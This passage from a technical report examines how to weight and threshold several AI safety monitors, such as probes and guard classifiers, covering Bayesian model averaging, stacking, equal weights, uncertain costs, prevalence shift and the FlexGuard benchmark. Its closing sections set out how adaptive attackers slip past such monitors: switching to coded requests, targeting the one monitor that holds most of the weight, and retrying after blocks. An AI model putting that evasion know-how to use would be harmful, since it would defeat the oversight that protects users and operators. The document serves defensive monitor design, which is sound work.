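If BMA did badly but stacking and logistic regression matched the direct search, the problem would be BMA's tendency to select one monitor, and operators could keep using either of the other two methods to set weights by predictive fit. If decision weights did better at the fixed threshold but not after every method's threshold was tuned, operators would only need to tune the threshold. Operators would have a reason to use decision weights if, after calibration and threshold tuning, those weights still gave a lower decision cost on attacks not used to set them.

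The researchers should also include a more flexible model, such as a small network that takes all four scores and minimises log loss. If this model had a lower decision cost than every weighted average, the pooling formula would be a bigger problem than the choice of weights.

The number of harmful inputs needed is manageable. If two methods have the same false-block rate and disagree on 4% of harmful inputs, and the same one is right in three-quarters of those cases, about 800 independent harmful inputs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Benign inputs are easier to collect but would need more computation in total, because observing about 100 false blocks at a false-block rate of 0.1% would take 100,000 of them.

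Anthropic already has much of this material. It has scores from a probe and two classifiers on about 7,000 attack exchanges and on the WildChat conversations, and has plotted how the share of successful attacks varies with the weight for each pair. Fitting a logistic regression to part of those scores and marking the resulting weight on the same plot would be a first direct comparison.

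## How reliably weights can be estimated: rare harms, uncertain costs, adaptive attackers

Every method for setting weights estimates them from one validation set, and another set of the same size would give somewhat different weights. The differences can be large in safety monitoring because most validation sets contain few harmful inputs, operators are unsure of their costs, and attackers change what they send.

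### How often a fresh validation set would reverse the ranking

In the example with monitors A and B, A's log loss was 19.4 nats lower over 10,000 requests, but B's decision cost was 180 units lower when a miss counted as much as 19 false blocks. The operator can calculate how likely each difference is to change sign in another 10,000 labeled requests from the same traffic, assuming that the original counts reflect the true rates and that the monitors' errors are independent given the label.

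Each lead is a sum of differences, one per request. Its variance between validation sets is very nearly the sum, over all kinds of request, of the expected number of requests of that kind times the squared difference for that kind.

| Kind of request | Expected number | A's gain in log loss, each | Share of variance | B's saving in cost, each | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both flag | 48.6 | 1.79 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
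| Harmful, only A flags | 5.4 | 6.74 | 245 | −19 | 1,949 |
| Harmful, only B flags | 41.4 | −3.48 | 501 | 19 | 14,945 |
| Harmful, neither flags | 4.6 | 1.47 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, only A flags | 5.7 | −2.30 | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| Benign, only B flags | 509.7 | 0.16 | 13 | −1 | 510 |
| All other benign | 9,384.6 | mostly near 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 957 | | 17,410 |

The standard deviations are the square roots of the totals, about 31 nats and 132 units. A's lead in fit is therefore only 0.63 standard deviations, while B's lead in cost is 1.36. By the normal approximation, the fit ranking would reverse on about 27% of fresh sets and the cost ranking on about 9%.

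Harmful requests make up 1% of the set but account for at least 95% of the variance in both the fit and cost comparisons, so the precision of each depends mostly on the 100 harmful requests among the 10,000. To reduce the chance of a reversed ranking to 5%, the operator would need about 69,000 labelled requests when ranking by fit and about 14,500 when ranking by cost.

Rankings by cost can be less stable than rankings by predictive fit. If a miss is as bad as 15 false blocks, B's lead shrinks to 36 units with a standard deviation of 105, and a fresh set would reverse it 37% of the time. Picking the wrong monitor would do little damage in that case, because the two have equal costs at a nearby ratio of 14. At a ratio of 200, B's lead is almost five standard deviations.

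The operator can be much more confident that pooling helps than about which monitor is better. At a ratio of 19, the equal-weight average would have a lower cost than A on about 99% of fresh sets and than B on more than 99%.

### Why BMA weights look more certain than they are

BMA turns a lead in log loss into odds by exponentiating it, without allowing for the lead's sampling error. Across fresh sets of 10,000 requests, it would give A more than 99% of the weight in 68% of sets, B more than 99% in 22%, and neither that much in the remaining 10%. An operator who saw only one set would probably conclude that the data were enough to choose between A and B.

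Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this pattern in published research. One well-known study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. Some version exceeded 99% in 35% of the resamples, but it was not always the same one: five different versions came out as conclusive winners. (The economists who ran the original study seem not to have believed the 99% either, since they carried on with a version that had scored 1%.)

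They also derived the variance of the log likelihood ratio for linear regression models. It grows with the distance between the two models' best predictions and does not depend directly on how wrong either model is. This is a problem for safety monitoring because operators pair a probe with a guard model because the two disagree, and that disagreement makes the BMA weights erratic. In the table above, the harmful requests that only one monitor flags produce 78% of the variance in fit.

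More data does not necessarily help. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how one of two equally bad models can get nearly all the posterior probability by chance. If A and B had the same expected log loss and the same standard deviation as before, BMA would give one of them over 99% of the weight in 88% of sets of 10,000 requests and in 99% of sets of a million. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), more data generally cannot fix a wrong model, although it reduces the influence of the prior.

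One remedy is to resample the validation set many times, compute the BMA weights each time and average them. In the example, this would lower A's weight from practically 1 to about 0.73. That is a big improvement, but B's flags would still not affect the decision, because they do so only when A's weight is 0.688 or less.

### When there are too few misses to count

Decision weights are hard to estimate for a good monitor because it misses few harmful inputs, so the estimate of its decision cost may rest on two or three misses, or on none. If a monitor misses none of n harmful examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, because a monitor with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of missing none. With 100 harmful examples and no misses, the true rate could still be 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmful examples with no misses.

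Comparing two good monitors is just as hard. Suppose C misses 1% of harmful inputs and D misses 3%, with independent errors and identical false blocks. On 100 harmful examples, C would miss fewer than D only about 78% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two would tie or D would look better, even though D lets through three times as many harmful inputs on average.

Log loss uses every score, not just the few on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the log-odds that C and D give to harmful inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that 1% of C's scores and 3% of D's fall below a threshold of 0.05. C's median score for a harmful input is then 0.85 and D's is 0.69. Over the same 100 examples, C's total log loss is expected to be about 28 nats lower than D's, with a standard deviation of 11 for the difference, so log loss ranks the two correctly more than 99%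 of the time.

Fit works well here because the two curves have the same shape, so the monitor with higher typical scores also has fewer misses. For A and B, by contrast, much of A's lead came from thresholds that the operator would never use. Log loss acts as a substitute for decision cost that can be less noisy but may be wrong on average. An operator with a few dozen harmful examples will often do better with log loss, provided the method keeps several monitors, as stacking does. An operator with thousands has enough examples to measure decision cost directly.

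### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have combined forecasts since the 1960s and have repeatedly found that a plain average does as well as one with carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It is a puzzle because equal weights are among the possible choices, so the best weights can never do worse than a plain average.

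The usual explanation is estimation error. The mathematics is simplest for two unbiased forecasts of a number, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. The best weight on the first is

η* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

and using a different weight η adds (η − η*)² × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) to the average squared error. Because the gap between the weights is squared, being moderately wrong costs little.

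Suppose one forecast has a 20% higher error variance than the other and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are 0.61 for the more accurate forecast and 0.39 for the other, but equal weights increase the squared error by only 1.3%. Estimating the weights from n past cases increases the squared error by about 1/n on average, so equal weights are more accurate on average unless there are more than about 77 cases. With eight forecasts there are seven weights to estimate, and the increase is about 7/n.

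*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, adds that the possible gain is often too small to offset this penalty. It also notes that structural changes hurt estimated weights more than equal ones, because weights that suited the old data may not suit the new. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions another reason, that the best weights for forecasts with little predictive value tend to be close to equal.

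The puzzle also arises with log loss. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated data for which the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, used half of it to estimate the weights, and tested them against equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test failed more than half the time to detect that equal weights were worse, for both squared error and log loss. An experiment that finds no significant difference between two sets of weights may therefore be too small to detect one. Their solution is to estimate the models and the weights together, which an operator who downloads finished guard models can't do.

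Recent methods still do not consistently beat simple averaging. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learns to combine two forecasting methods beat their plain average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the data set.

Economists often have a few dozen observations, while operators of monitors have thousands, but the operators' effective sample size is closer to the number of harmful examples. Decision costs are also flat over wide ranges of weights. In the example of A and B, any weight from 0.055 to 0.688 leads to the same decisions, and Anthropic's tuned weights of 0.55 and 0.45 were close to equal. Equal weights seem a sensible default for a few monitors of similar quality.

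Equal weights are a bad default when monitors differ greatly in quality. Suppose one good monitor scores a request 0.3, and seven weak ones score it 0.01. The average is 0.046, so a system with a threshold of 0.05 allows the request. Reichelt and colleagues found that equal weights sometimes beat Bayesian model averaging, but warn that in other cases they can do very badly. The review describes a procedure that drops forecasts worse than a simple benchmark, as well as one of any pair with highly correlated errors. An operator could screen monitors the same way and then average the rest.

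Methods between these extremes pull estimated weights towards safer values. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that the common requirement that weights be non-negative and add up to 1 also does this. When forecasts are highly correlated, unconstrained estimates tend to include negative weights, and the constraint has the same effect as shrinking the noisy covariances used to calculate them. An operator can go further by averaging the estimated weights with equal ones.

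Weights tuned to a particular part of the problem have a mixed record. The review cites work in which weights chosen for accuracy in the tail of a distribution always outperformed log-loss weights in volatile periods. It also cites other work in which tuning the weights to the relevant score did not always help.

### When the operator is unsure of the costs

Decision weights need a cost ratio, and few operators could defend a figure of exactly 19. Many could say that a miss is somewhere between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false block, which puts the threshold between 1/51 and 1/11. Flores and colleagues derived versions of log loss and the Brier score that count only the thresholds in such a range, from a to b. The calculation is simple. The operator moves any score below a up to a and any score above b down to b. If s′ is the result, the limited log loss is

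ln(b / s′) for a harmful input, and ln((1 − a) / (1 − s′)) for a benign one.

For the range from 10 to 50, this gives A a total of 71.0 and B a total of 53.8. This ranking reverses the one from ordinary log loss and agrees with the costs. It would be reversed in only about 5% of new samples of 10,000 requests.

An operator can also use this score for stacking, by choosing the weights that give the pooled scores the lowest limited log loss. In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.52. Ordinary stacking gave it 0.63, much nearer the edge of the safe range, and a direct search for the lowest cost could not distinguish among weights from 0.06 to 0.68. The limited score does better than both because it is unaffected by errors in probabilities that could never change a decision, but still rewards accuracy near the thresholds that matter. Here the requests that B alone flags are the only group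 whose true probability is inside the range of those thresholds, and a weight of 0.52 gives them a score equal to that probability, 0.075.

The operator still has to choose the range. In the breast cancer example, Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the range's limits did not affect the ranking of the models.

A company with several customers may face several plausible distributions of thresholds and not know how to weight them. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, designs a single loss that protects against the worst of them. The method takes the highest density that any of the distributions gives each threshold, rescales the resulting curve, and raises it to a set minimum wherever it falls below that level, so that every threshold gets some weight. Sharma proves that, for a fixed total weight, this loss gives the best possible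 guarantee on the extra decision cost under the worst distribution. In a test with three distributions, the guarantee was 30% tighter than the Brier score's.

The models trained with this loss were hardly any better, though. Sharma fitted simple models to simulated data and measured the extra decision cost under the worst distribution, in thousandths:

| Training loss | Model of the right form | Model of the wrong form |
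|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.7 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 17.0 |
| Sharma's loss | 0.30 | 17.0 |

Log loss did best when the model could represent the truth. When it couldn't, Sharma's loss reduced the extra cost by 4% compared with log loss, but so did the plain Brier score. The guarantee also requires thresholds to be spread over a range, so it does not cover an operator with one fixed threshold.

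Another approach keeps the ordinary score and adds a penalty for wrong decisions. With three or more classes, the Brier score can rate a forecast that picks the wrong class above one that picks the right class. A large enough penalty on wrong picks prevents this. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, calculates the smallest penalty that works and finds that an earlier published penalty was 4 times too large for three classes and about 2 times too large for twenty. In experiments that used the penalised score to decide which version of a model to keep, larger penalties were associated with slightly better classifiers on ten-class problems, but the improvement was indistinguishable from noise, and it did not appear with 47 classes.

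A block-or-allow system needs a different penalty, because Ahmadian's treats all mistakes alike. With a threshold of 0.05, the system blocks a request that has a 6% chance of being harmful, but Ahmadian's penalty would discourage this because the block is usually wrong. An operator could add to the log loss a multiple of the decision cost, which is F for a false block and M for a miss. The true probabilities would still minimize the expected sum, because they minimize both parts. The operator would have to tune the multiple, which determines how much the weights depend on decision cost rather than predictive fit.

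### When products differ in strictness

Uncertainty about costs is different from uncertainty about what counts as harmful. The same story may violate the rules of a children's app but not those of a forum for adult fiction. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem by having annotators sort prompts and replies into five severity levels, from benign to extreme. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate policy also allows low-severity content, and the loose policy prohibits only the top two levels.

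Ding and colleagues also trained a guard called FlexGuard that gives each input a severity score from 0 to 100, so operators can apply a different threshold for each policy. The table shows F1 scores for prompts. They tuned the thresholds of Qwen3Guard and FlexGuard separately for each policy, and gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, written instructions instead. The last row follows from the benchmark's composition.

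| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Half of the prompts are violations under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer, even if the classifier is no worse, so this explains some of the decline under looser policies. It can't explain why Qwen3Guard drops by 16 points and FlexGuard by only 6, since both were tested on the same prompts.

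Changing an ordinary guard's threshold isn't enough to adapt it to a different policy, because its score is the probability of a violation, not the severity. It may give a mild insult a score of 99% under a strict rule and a veiled question about explosives only 50%. Raising the threshold to suit a looser policy would then allow the question before the insult.

The ranking of the guards also changes. Qwen3Guard is 12 points ahead of GPT-5 under the strict policy and 4 points behind under the loose one. A company that runs the same monitors in several products therefore can't assume one set of weights will suit every product. When the policy changes, the labels change, so the company has to re-estimate fit weights as well as decision weights.

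### When the share of harmful traffic changes

Developers add extra harmful examples to validation sets because a random sample of traffic would contain too few. Any cost they compute on such a set is wrong for live traffic unless they reweight the losses. If a share π₀ of the set is harmful and the share in live traffic is π, Flores and colleagues multiply the loss on each harmful input by π/π₀ and the loss on each benign input by (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). The scores also need the odds correction described earlier. Both corrections assume that the harmful inputs in the set look like those in live traffic, and that the benign inputs do too.

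Tuning a threshold on a set full of violations can make a guard flag far too much. Ding and colleagues report that WildGuard's F1 scores for replies are 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. Flagging every reply would give exactly these scores, so tuning on such a set had apparently produced a guard that blocks everything. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends stating the threshold and the prevalence in the target population with every reported figure.

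Correcting the scores can matter much more than the choice of weights. Suppose the operator of A and B moves them from traffic that is 1% harmful to traffic that is 0.1% harmful, still with equal weights, a threshold of 0.05 and a miss as bad as 19 false blocks. For 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| System | False blocks | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, uncorrected scores | 5,204 | 4.6 | 5,291 |
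| Equal weights, corrected scores | 61 | 46 | 935 |
| No monitors | 0 | 100 | 1,900 |

The operator would do better to switch the monitors off than to run them without the correction. For any weight on A above about 0.11, the corrected system blocks only what A flags, which is now the right decision. BMA puts nearly all the weight on A, so it would also be right in this traffic, although it was wrong when harm was ten times as common.

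Reweighting a sample to match live traffic can also make the estimated cost depend on a small number of false blocks. For example, if the sample has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs and 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, one false block counts as much as about 53 misses after reweighting, even if a miss is 19 times as bad. A monitor with a 1% false-block rate makes only about ten false blocks on this sample, so chance alone could easily change its estimated cost by a third.

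The operator can plan for this when it collects labels. For a fixed number of labelled inputs, the estimated cost is most precise when

harmful : benign = πM√(m(1 − m)) : (1 − π)F√(f(1 − f)),

where m is the miss rate and f the false-block rate. With prevalence at 0.1%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%, about 5% of the inputs should be harmful if a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks, and about 38% if it is as bad as 200. Both shares are far above the live rate of 0.1%, but also below the half that many benchmarks use.

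Operators often have only a rough idea of the live prevalence. Flores and colleagues handle this by fixing the cost ratio and averaging the results over a range of prevalences. They give equal ratios of prevalence equal weight, so in a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. They warn that the estimates can have high variance when costs are unequal and prevalence shifts, which is the usual situation for a safety monitor.

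### When attackers adapt

None of these corrections works if the harmful inputs change, and attackers have good reason to change them. The 3/n bound on the miss rate applies to new attacks from the same source as the old ones, but not to attacks from someone searching for inputs the monitors miss.

Suppose 90% of the attacks in a validation set are plain requests and 10% are in code. One set of weights misses 2% of the plain requests and 60% of the coded ones, while another misses 10% of each. The first set has the lower average miss rate, 7.8% against 10%, so any method that minimises average cost would choose it. But attackers who tried both kinds would soon send everything in code. The first set would then miss 60% of attacks, and the second would still miss 10%.

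An operator who expects this can choose the weights to minimise

F × (false blocks) + N × (the highest value of Mⱼ × miss rate for any attack type j),

where N is the expected number of attacks and Mⱼ is the cost of missing one of type j. False blocks stay an average because ordinary users aren't trying to get blocked. Giving each type its own cost prevents a harmless trick from dominating the result.

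The miss rate for the worst attack type is harder to estimate than the average. Suppose there are 20 attack types with 50 examples each, and the true miss rate is 10% for all of them. The highest observed rate would typically be about 18% by chance, and an operator who adjusted the weights to reduce it would be responding to sampling error. It helps to pull each type's rate towards the overall average before looking for the highest, and to merge types that exploit the same weakness. Even then, the calculation covers only attack types someone has already thought of.

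Adaptive attackers are also a reason to keep weights spread out. With equal weights on two monitors and a threshold of 0.05, an attacker has to keep both scores below 0.1, because a higher score from either one would block the request. If one monitor has 99% of the weight, the attacker only has to evade that one. The other could score the request 0.9 and still add just 0.009 to the weighted average. BMA concentrates weight like this, and so does Gibbs weighting once enough labels accumulate.

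Refining the weights gives little protection against attackers who keep trying. If a system misses 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. Better weights that reduced the miss rate to 8% would lower that chance to 57%. Limiting how often someone can try again after a block would probably help more.
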